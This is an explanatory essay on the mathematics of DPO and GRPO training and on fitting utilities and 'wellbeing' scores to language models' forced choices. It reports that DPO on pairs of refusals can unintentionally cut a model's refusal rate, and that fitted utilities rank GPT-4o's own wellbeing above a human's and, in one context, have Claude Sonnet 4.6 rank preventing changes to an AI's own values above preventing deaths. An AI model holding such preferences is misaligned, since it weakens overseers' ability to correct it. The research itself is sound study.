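Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and that of the rejected one by 15. The gap between them grows by 10, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31. The loss would drop by the same amount if the preferred response had gained 5 and the rejected one had lost 5, but in the first case the preferred response becomes about 148 times less likely. Accuracy figures may not reveal this drop either. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often training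 raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and notes that both probabilities may fall even when the relative probability rises.

A prompt-dependent constant matters more in DPO than in an ordinary reward model because DPO's reward is a log-probability, so adding a constant to it multiplies the responses' probabilities. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that one can take any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, rescale the probabilities of all the responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor, and give the remaining probability to any other responses without increasing the loss. For example, if the data has two responses to a prompt, the loss is the same whether their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.003 and 0.001, even though the second policy gives the remaining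 99.6% to other responses.

### Why the preferred response falls

This freedom doesn't explain why training would lower the preferred response's probability in the first place. The explanation is that the two responses share the network's parameters. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g^+ - g^-$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

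$$\Delta\log\pi(y^+|x) \propto \|g^+\|^2 - g^+\cdot g^-, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y^-|x) \propto g^+\cdot g^- - \|g^-\|^2$$

If $g^+ = (1, 0)$ and $g^- = (2, 1)$, the change is −1 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one. The margin increases by 2, but the step that makes the rejected response less likely also makes the preferred one less likely because their gradients overlap.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the preferred response's likelihood "likelihood displacement", and trace it to similarity between the two responses. They first studied one-word answers, where the explanation is easiest to follow. A DPO step moves the final hidden state towards the preferred word's output embedding and away from the rejected word's. Apart from an amount shared by all other words, the log-probability of another word $z$ then changes in proportion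 to

$$w_z \cdot (w_{y^+} - w_{y^-})$$

As a simplified example, suppose each word's embedding is one number that measures how negative the word is, with 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state in the direction 1 − 2 = −1. If we ignore changes to the embeddings, a step of size 1 changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1. Starting probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% become 8%, 41% and 51%. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has become the most likely answer.

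Something similar happened in real models. Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, and repeated this with ten different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

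Kim and colleagues found that a single gradient step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response, while a step on a large batch lowered it for many preferred responses. They attribute the decrease to interference between similar responses. The one-prompt experiments show that displacement doesn't require a large batch, at least when training runs longer.

For longer responses, the theory also depends on the hidden states the model passes through as it produces each token. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of these states for the preferred and rejected responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

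$$\text{CHES} = H^+\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the change in $\log\pi(y^+|x)$ above, with the sign reversed and hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in $\log\pi(y^+|x)$. The derivation assumes training can adjust each hidden state freely, and it sets some coefficients to one because they are mostly positive in practice.

The approximation worked well in tests. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits separating the texts and the overlap between their last hidden states, didn't predict displacement.

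### Training to refuse, with the opposite result

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each generate two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses, and a reward model broke ties. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO, aiming only to make it refuse.

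The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Because the models already refused often, both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, the probability of the preferred refusal fell with it, and compliance became more likely. As in the one-word experiments, the pair contained no information about the response that became more likely.

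One remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. The adjustment was needed because the original score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Training on human-labeled pairs from a range of other models also avoided the problem.

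Pairs with one refusal and one compliant response tended to have low CHES scores, while pairs with two refusals or two compliant responses tended to have high scores. A developer who already has refusal labels could therefore probably get much of the benefit by dropping the same-type pairs. The CHES score has the advantage of needing no labels, but its usefulness on general instruction-following data is still unproven.

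### When a fall in likelihood is harmless

Razin and colleagues point out that displacement is often benign. When they trained models to prefer "Yes" over "No", much of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes" or "Yes" with a leading space. DPO has also made many models better at following instructions, despite displacement.

A fall in the preferred response's probability can even be correct. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 40%, the rejected one 40%, and a third response that isn't in the data 20%. If their true rewards are 1, 0 and 3 and $\lambda$ is 1, the KL-regularized optimum gives them 20%, 7% and 73%. The preferred response's probability halves because the third response is better. But the DPO loss would be the same if the 73% went to a harmful response instead, since the loss has no term for responses outside the data. To tell the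 two cases apart, a developer has to look at what the trained model writes, as was done to measure the refusal rates.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small language model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and measured where the probability moved. The log-probability of preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of rejected ones by 26.35, while that of the model's top-ranked output rose by 5.85.

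Softmax explains this concentration. Suppose three options have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last one. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes them by +0.90, +0.09 and −0.99, because the other two logits rise in proportion to their options' probabilities. The new probabilities are 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The second option loses more than half its probability even though training didn't target it. Pushing down an already unlikely response therefore mostly raises the probability of whatever the model already favored.

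### Remedies that change the loss

In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ below 1, which weakens the push against it. They prove that a single step with this loss leaves the preferred response more likely than a step of ordinary DPO would when the two responses' gradients have a positive dot product, as they did for 71.4% of test pairs. The margin usually ends up smaller, so they recommend a factor close to 1. In the earlier example, however, the shifted margin changes by $-5 + 15f$, so the loss still falls whenever $f$ is above one third.

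Another approach penalizes a fall in absolute likelihood. The simplest version adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss, $-\alpha\log\pi(y^+|x)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a fall of 5 in the preferred response's log-likelihood adds 0.5 to the loss, which outweighs the 0.38 reduction from the larger margin. In the refusal experiment, this term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) counts a change to the model as favorable only if it makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The change in the example fails this test because it makes the preferred response less likely.

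Mouiche and Bahi reduce the push only when the rejected response is already unlikely. They multiply its log-ratio by a gate

$$g = \sigma\big(50(s - 0.1)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. When $s$ is 0.2, the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. When $s$ is 0.05, the gate is 0.08, and a further fall in the rejected response barely reduces the loss. *ACPO* (2026) also scales down the rejected response's reward during training, for models that handle images as well as text.

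The table gives Mouiche and Bahi's results for Pythia-410M, as changes in log-probability from the model before preference training. IPO trains towards a fixed, finite margin, and Cal-DPO trains the implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Extra fine-tuning before DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
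| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated Cal-DPO | +7.15 | +1.51 | −1.04 |

The preferred responses fell severely in the two cases with the largest margins. IPO and gated DPO have the same margin, but the preferred responses fell under IPO and rose under gated DPO. Cal-DPO did nearly as well as gated DPO without a gate, so fixing the level of the rewards may be enough. The problem also varies by model, since ordinary DPO lowered the preferred responses of LLaMA-7B by only 0.06 on the same data. There is little evidence that gating improves the models' actual responses. Judge models preferred the gated models' answers 52% to 69% of the time, but on only 30 prompts, and Mouiche and Bahi didn't test safety.

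Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss still follows when the KL penalty in its starting objective covers only the responses in the data. If $t$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, the penalty on that response is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The optimum of this objective cuts every response in the data to at most 37% of its reference probability, as long as some response outside the data has at least as high a reward.

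SquaredPO replaces $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. Its loss divides each log-ratio, $\log t$, by $t$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and both log-ratios start at 0. If only the preferred response's log-ratio falls by 3, the loss rises to 0.85 under DPO and to 6.0 under SquaredPO. If only the rejected response's log-ratio falls by 3, the loss is 0.55 under DPO and 0.002 under SquaredPO, so lowering it further would barely reduce the SquaredPO loss.

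Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model. After one pass through the data, DPO won 51.8% of the comparisons and SquaredPO 50.8%. After four passes, DPO won only 34.7% and SquaredPO 51.0%. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. The new loss thus prevented the decline that DPO showed with longer training but hardly improved on the original model, although the settings were standard ones for DPO. Their condition on the penalty is also necessary but not sufficient, and preferred responses still lost some probability.

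### Advantages within a group

GRPO doesn't need preference pairs. For each prompt, the model samples a group of $G$ answers, and a checker or reward model scores them. Each answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

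Rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. Rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 give the same advantages. Training therefore makes an answer that scores 0.1 in the first group more likely and an answer that scores 0.9 in the second less likely, because a positive advantage means only that an answer scored above its group's mean.

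This is less alarming than it sounds, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the direction of training on average. The expected contribution of any baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the answer is

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\, b\, \nabla\log\pi(y|x) = b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y|x) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, subtracting the same baseline from every answer's reward leaves the expected gradient pointing towards higher average reward. The baseline makes the gradient estimate from a few samples less noisy. Using the group average as the baseline also removes any constant the reward model adds to the scores of all answers to the same prompt.

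The group mean does depend on the answer, because it includes the answer's own reward. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that $R_i - \mu$ equals $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between $R_i$ and the mean reward of the other answers, so using the group mean only makes the steps smaller. In the first group above, the other three answers average 0.033. The first answer's reward is 0.067 higher, and three quarters of that is 0.05.

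### Rewards that depend on the other answers

The argument for the baseline fails if an answer affects the rewards of the rest of its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards for diversity, which developers add to stop a model from always giving the same answer. Suppose two answers each score 0.8 for quality and each get a bonus of 1 if they differ. Their total reward is then 1.8 each if they differ and 0.8 each if they are identical. Every advantage is zero in both cases, so GRPO can't reward diversity with groups of two.

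In larger groups, a distinctive answer still raises the other answers' bonuses, which raises the mean that GRPO subtracts. Gao and colleagues prove that a bonus for differences between pairs of answers keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four, three sevenths in groups of eight, and less than half in groups of any size. Their correction, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's mean reward.

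GRPO and Team-GRPO were both tested on survey questions, with rewards meant to make a 9-billion-parameter model's answers match the distribution of human opinion. With two samples per question, the model trained with GRPO collapsed onto the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Team-GRPO reduced the error to 0.08.

### What dividing by the spread changes

Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change than subtracting the mean, because it removes the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages as 0.001, 0, 0 and 0.001, so a trivial difference or noise in the reward model can have the same effect as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

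One extreme reward can also distort the advantages of the other answers. With rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the third answer has an advantage of +0.45. If a reward model mistakenly gives the fourth answer a reward of 50, the third answer's advantage becomes −0.53. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) warns that outliers can shrink or reverse the advantages of normal answers even when the ranking is correct.

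For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes which prompts matter most. Let $p$ be the model's chance of solving a prompt. Without the division, training raises the average of $p$. With it, in large groups, training raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which climbs fastest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Going from 50% to 52% on one prompt improves average success more than going from 5% to 6% on another, but it raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ less (0.040 against 0.044).

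The division changes the training objective rather than just rescaling it, and a developer may want that change. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO made progress on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, a version without the division, stalled on them.

Neither version learns anything from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, since every advantage is zero. Bay and Yearick calculate that this would happen to 44% of groups of eight answers on Big-Math, a collection of over 215,000 problems. DAPO, another variant, discards these groups and samples more.

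Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show that the remaining groups give a biased estimate of the model's success rate. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight with mixed results must contain at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125. Before dividing by the spread, a correct answer then gets an advantage of at most 0.875, instead of 0.95 relative to the true success rate. The division doesn't remove this bias. Their method, which gives hard prompts more weight, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. However, they acknowledge that the mean-centered advantage is unbiased when one counts every group, including those with no signal. The improvement is therefore better evidence that emphasizing hard prompts helps than that the expected gradient is wrong.

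### When every answer is bad

If a checker gives every failed answer a zero, a group of failures has no effect. With graded rewards, the least bad failure in such a group gets a positive advantage. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct, with rewards of 1 or 0.5 for a right judgement and −1 or −2 for a wrong one. One wrong judgement scored −1 in a group with a mean of −1.125, so it got an advantage of +0.125. In one early training batch, 18% of the sampled judgements were wrong but had positive advantages.

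Their correction keeps the baseline from falling below a minimum standard, here zero, so a failed answer never gets a positive advantage. This is another way to bring a meaningful zero into training. But a negative advantage doesn't guarantee that an answer becomes less likely. Suppose a model produces a mild failure with probability 87%, a severe failure with probability 12% and the correct answer with probability 1%, and a group of eight answers contains seven mild failures and one severe one. The table shows the effect of one gradient step of size 1 on the logits, without dividing by the spread.

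| Answer | Reward | Logit change, group mean as baseline | Logit change, baseline of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild failure | −1 | +0.875 | +0.83 |
| Severe failure | −2 | −0.875 | −0.92 |
| Correct | 1 | 0 | +0.09 |

With a baseline of zero, all eight samples have negative advantages, but the mild failure still gains probability because the update pushes the severe one down more strongly relative to how often the model produces it. The correct answer's probability falls from 1% to about 0.5% under both baselines because the model didn't sample it. The effects could differ in a real network, which shares parameters between answers, but the example shows why changing the baseline can't substitute for sampling a good answer.

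In the experiments, the minimum standard slightly improved accuracy on the subject the models weren't trained on and slightly reduced it on the one they were. Models trained on coding problems judged 61.7% of mathematics problems correctly with the standard and 60.2% without it, but they judged 65.5% of coding problems correctly with it and 67.1% without it. For models trained on mathematics, the standard raised accuracy on coding by only 0.2 points and lowered it on mathematics by 1.5.

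## Utilities fitted to a model's forced choices

Reward models score a language model's answers. Researchers also fit scores to a language model's own choices by repeatedly asking it which of two outcomes it would prefer. These scores are the basis for claims that a model values lives in one country above lives in another, or that it finds some conversations good and others bad. The claims about lives mostly require only differences between scores, but a claim that an experience is bad also requires a zero point that separates good from bad.

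### From choices to a scale

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome $x$ a mean utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$. Each choice works as if the language model drew a utility for both outcomes from bell curves with these means and spreads and picked the higher one. The predicted chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

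$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $s$ is the combined spread, and $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If $x$ has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.6, and $y$ has a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.8, the chance is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. Doubling all four numbers and then adding 10 to both means gives 12 and 1.2 for $x$, and 10 and 1.6 for $y$. The chance is still 84%. The choices therefore determine neither the zero nor the unit, which makes this an interval scale like Celsius. (In the Bradley-Terry model the amount of noise is the same for every item, and that fixes the unit.)

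The sizes of the gaps between utilities come from how inconsistently the model chooses. If it picks $x$ over $z$ every time, the data show only that the gap is large compared with the noise. But suppose it picks $x$ over $y$ 84% of the time and $y$ over $z$ 84% of the time, and all three utilities have the same spread. The fit then puts $x$ twice as far above $z$ as above $y$, and predicts that the model will pick $x$ over $z$ 98% of the time. Researchers can check predictions like this on pairs they left out of the fit.

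### What the utilities predict

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the forced choices of 23 models, using a set of 500 outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Utilities fitted to larger models also better predicted choices left out of the fitting. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results would be the same if the utility scale had a different zero and unit.

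The claim that larger models' utilities become more alike needs more care because it relies on cosine similarity. Suppose two models have opposite utilities for three outcomes, (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is −1. Adding 10 to every utility changes neither model's choices but raises the similarity to 0.99. If researchers first subtract each model's mean utility, cosine similarity equals ordinary correlation, and adding a constant no longer changes it.

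### How many lives equal one life

The best-known results from *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates. For each good $X$, such as lives saved in a country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities $N$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

To find how many units $M$ of good $Y$ are worth $N$ units of $X$, one sets the two utilities equal:

$$\ln M = \frac{a_X \ln N + b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}$$

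Adding a constant to every utility raises $b_X$ and $b_Y$ equally, so it cancels. Doubling every utility doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, leaving its value unchanged. The exchange rate is therefore meaningful, whereas the claim that a model values $X$ twice as much as $Y$ depends on an arbitrary choice of zero.

The utilities fitted by this method imply that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. They also rank the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.

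A rate can be misleading even if it doesn't depend on arbitrary constants. Suppose one Japanese life has a utility 0.23 higher than one American life, and both curves have the same slope. The table shows the resulting rate for three invented slopes.

| Slope of both curves | American lives equal to one Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 |

In the last row, the model's choices barely respond to the number of lives, so it takes ten lives to offset a small gap between countries. A rate of 10 to 1 could come from strong favouritism between countries or from weak favouritism combined with near-indifference to the number of lives. Publishing the slopes next to the rates would distinguish the two.

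The rate also depends on the quantity when the slopes differ. If the Japanese curve has a slope of 1, the American curve has a slope of 0.8, and the Japanese intercept is 2.3 higher, one Japanese life equals about 18 American lives. At 100 Japanese lives, each one equals about 56 American lives.

Mazeika and colleagues dropped goods whose curves fitted badly, using a cut-off of 0.05 for the mean squared error. This cut-off is meaningful only if the unit of utility is stated, because doubling every utility quadruples the squared error. A more direct check on a rate would be to ask the model to choose between 10 American lives and 1 Japanese life. If the curves are right, it should choose each about half the time.

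### "No change" as the zero

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such utilities stay the same when the task changes. The researchers gave five models the same choices in a plain prompt and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason briefly before answering. The researchers compared every pair of the 50 outcomes 20 times in each context.

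To line up the five fits for each model, they set the utility of "no change" to zero. A positive utility then means that the model tends to prefer the outcome to no change. Ratios also become meaningful, as comparisons of distance from "no change". If $A$ has a utility of 2 and $B$ has a utility of 1, then $A$ is twice as far from "no change" as $B$.

Their "exchange rate" is the absolute value of such a ratio, $|\mu_A/\mu_B|$. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest value across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. In *Utility Engineering*, an exchange rate is instead the amount of one good that has the same utility as a given amount of another. If a Japanese life scores 2.2 and an American life 2.0, the ratio is 1.1, but the *Utility Engineering* method with a slope of 0.1 gives 7.4 American lives for one Japanese life.

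For the same reason, the ratios don't support Trhlik and colleagues' statement that the monetary equivalent of a human life can nearly double between contexts. That would follow only if utility rose in proportion to money. If utility instead rises with the natural logarithm of money, and $1 counts as no change, with a utility of zero, then $1,000 has a utility of 6.9 and $1 million has twice that.

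Ratios are also unstable when an outcome is close to the anchor. Utilities of 1 and 0.1 have a ratio of 10. If "no change" becomes slightly less attractive and both utilities rise by 0.1, the ratio drops to 5.5, although the gap between them is the same. This may explain some of the largest shifts, which exceeded a factor of 38 for the top 5% of pairs in the average model. It can't explain all of them, because the typical ratio still varied by a factor of 1.92 when the researchers divided by the utility of receiving $1 million, which should be far from zero.

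### Preferences that move with the question

The rankings in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* don't depend on the anchor, so they are better evidence of instability. The overall order of the 50 outcomes was similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But in the average model, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. One of the least stable orders was for averting deaths and adding years of life in different regions, the kind of comparison behind the exchange rates for lives. Between the two contexts that differed most, the rank correlation for these outcomes averaged 0.71 and was only 0.42 for Qwen3-30B.

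When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. When it was writing a video script, it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts for none. A researcher who tested only the plain prompt would have missed this ranking. In a separate test of Llama-3.3-70B's country preferences, changing the context produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10%.

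The measured preference also depends on how the model is asked. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) measured eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, in five ways. One was a forced choice, another asked the model to predict its own choice, and a third asked directly for an exchange rate. In the other two, the model could collect points only by accepting an outcome that became steadily worse, and the score was the level at which it stopped.

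Three models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. Among the other five, 87.6% of the variation that distinguished one model's preferences from another's depended on the method of asking. In simulated data with no such effect, this share stayed below 36.5% in 95% of cases. Hung estimates that a study would need about 38 methods to measure a model's profile of preferences with a reliability of 0.80.

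This result casts doubt on the gaps between scores and on their order. An arbitrary zero can't explain it, because Hung standardized the scores for each combination of model and method, which removes differences in both zero and unit.

However, Hung's percentage covers only differences between models, so it leaves out preferences that all models share, which may be more stable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they chose and found that all 20 had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. It could therefore be safer to conclude that language models tend to avoid a task than that one model avoids it more than another.

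### A zero between good and bad experiences

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) applies the same Thurstonian method to conversations instead of states of the world. The researchers placed two transcripts in a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". They call the fitted scores "experienced utility" and take no position on whether the models are conscious.

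The Center's summary page lists 18 kinds of conversation, with a zero point separating good from bad. A user's positive personal reflection scores +2.30, and an attempt to jailbreak the model (get around its safety training) scores −1.63. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the paper, these scores are Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

As with reward scores, the comparisons alone can't determine this zero, so it requires further information or an assumption. The summary page marks the zero without explaining how it was found, and *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical assessment of the evidence, mentions only "a technique for locating an absolute zero point". The meaning of the zero depends on that technique. Three kinds of data the researchers collected could each provide a zero.

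| Data | What a utility of zero would mean |
|---|---|
| Ratings from 1 to 7, with 4 labeled "neither happy nor unhappy" | The model rates the experience as neutral |
| Comparisons of bundles of experiences | Adding the experience makes a bundle neither better nor worse |
| A tool for ending the conversation | The model is as likely to leave as to stay |

Choices involving bundles of experiences can fix a zero point if a bundle's utility is the sum of its parts' utilities. Suppose experience A has a utility of 1 and B has −0.5, so the bundle has 0.5. The model should then prefer A alone to A with B. Adding 1 to every utility would give A 2, B 0.5 and the bundle 1.5, but A and B would now sum to 2.5, so only the original zero point keeps the utilities additive. Real utilities may not be additive, since a second pleasant conversation may add less than the first.

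*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* argues that a natural zero shouldn't exist if the model has only relative rankings. That is correct, but a procedure for locating the zero can return a number whether or not anything changes at that utility. For instance, one can always find the utility at which the average rating is 4. The evidence for a natural zero would be stronger if several procedures put it in the same place.

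### What agreement between measures shows

The published agreement is a correlation between the models' ratings and the utilities fitted to their comparisons. It averaged 0.47 across 42 models and was higher in more capable models. At 0.47, either measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other. More importantly, the correlation can't show where zero belongs, because adding 0.4 or 40 to every utility would leave it unchanged. It supports the order of the experiences and the gaps between them, but it doesn't show which ones are bad.

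The same applies to the behavioural evidence. The researchers told models they could call a function, end_conversation(), at any point, and models called it more often in conversations with lower utility. Williams describes this as much closer to a test of valence (the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state) than the evidence in two related studies. But the relationship was much stronger in some models than in others, and Williams suggests another explanation. A model that has learned which requests are inappropriate might both leave those conversations and report that they made it sad.

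The utility at which a model begins to prefer leaving a conversation could be far below neutral, because the model might have other reasons to stay, such as a user who needs help. A tool for leaving conversations therefore may not locate the zero of the utility scale. If a model ended 1% of ordinary conversations and 20% of the worst ones, it would never reach even odds, and every conversation would count as good by that standard. This matters in practice because Anthropic has given Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 a tool for leaving abusive conversations, as *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) notes.

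Research on people has the same difficulty. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) reviews attempts to find the neutral point on a 0–10 wellbeing scale. The estimates average 2.82, well below the midpoint, but vary substantially. Questions about neutral wellbeing give higher values than questions about death or whether life is worth living. The institute recommends that researchers show how their results change with different neutral points.

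Another option is to include a choice whose utility is defined as zero. *Social Priors* (2026) lets models opt out of both tasks, gives opting out a utility of zero, and requires models to complete the task they pick. A positive utility then means that the model would rather do the task than opt out. As with the outside option for annotators, this comparison is clear, but it doesn't show whether the task is pleasant.

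### Small shifts and the wellbeing index

Several categories on the summary page score close to zero, including legal and compliance tasks (+0.13) and handling nonsensical input (−0.04). The table shows how many of the 18 categories would be non-negative if all their scores shifted by the same amount.

| Shift | Non-negative categories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7 | 39% |
| None | 8 | 44% |
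| +0.05 | 9 | 50% |
| +0.15 | 10 | 56% |
| +0.4 | 13 | 72% |

Lowering the zero point by 0.4, only about a tenth of the distance between the highest and lowest categories, would turn tedious work and sexual requests from bad experiences into good ones. The ranking doesn't depend on the zero point, so jailbreak attempts would still rank below conversations with a user in crisis, and coding would still rank above tedious work.

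The AI Wellbeing Index needs a zero point because it measures the share of interactions, on a fixed set, that are not "confidently negative". Requiring confidence makes the index somewhat less sensitive to where the zero is set, since an interaction just below zero may not count as confidently negative. But moving the zero still changes which interactions count, and the size of the effect depends on how many lie near the boundary.

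The index is also used to compare models, each with its own fitted scale. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest wellbeing of the leading models and Grok 4.20 the highest, and that smaller models generally score higher than larger ones from the same family. The index is a share, so it doesn't depend on the scale's unit. But if the procedure sets the zero slightly too high for one model and slightly too low for another, their order can reverse.

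Greater consistency could also make larger models look less happy. Suppose two models both give a conversation a mean utility of −0.3, but the first has a spread of 0.5 and the second 0.1. The first model's utility falls below zero 73% of the time, and the second's 99.9%. If "confidently negative" means below zero at least 95% of the time, the conversation is confidently negative only for the second model. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models choose more decisively, so a definition based on spread could lower their index scores even if the mean utilities were the same. Publishing the means and spreads would show whether this happens.

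Changes within one model are easier to interpret. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* describes optimized images that look like noise to people but that models strongly prefer. These images raised the share of positive experiences from 79.3% to 96.3%. If the zero point stayed the same, the direction of this change doesn't depend on exactly where it was. Average ratings also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, although the optimization used only forced choices.

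### Preferences without pleasure or pain

Williams accepts that the models' reports are fairly coherent but doubts that they measure anything like pleasure or pain. A utility function can summarize choices without causing them. The researchers found that a simple readout of a model's internal state predicted its choices with 82.9% accuracy, close to the 84.6% achieved by utilities fitted directly to the choices. But they didn't test whether changing that state changed the model's behaviour. Williams cites a later experiment by Gilg and colleagues that tested this for choices between tasks. Pushing the state along a "preference" direction changed Gemma-3-27B's choices as predicted but had no effect on a larger Qwen model. Removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged.

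Even something confirmed to cause a model's choices could be a preference, a judgement about value or part of a role the model is playing. Preferences only rank options, so a model can prefer creative writing to tedious work without either being bad for it. Pleasure and pain, however, differ in sign, and Williams lists a signed internal state among the minimum requirements for valence. Without a justified zero, a finding that models have bad experiences shows only that they prefer some experiences to others.

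*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) defends this kind of measurement against earlier sceptics, though not against Williams in particular. It counts a welfare state as real enough to study if several measures of it agree and if it predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. It also tests whether models fine-tuned to have higher or lower welfare still differ from the original model when both receive the same conversation history. These are sensible tests of whether the measurements reflect something stable, and they answer part of the concern raised by Hung's results. Only the test of agreement between measures could support a zero point, and only if researchers compare where each measure places it. If they compare correlations instead, raising every category by 0.4 would not change the result.
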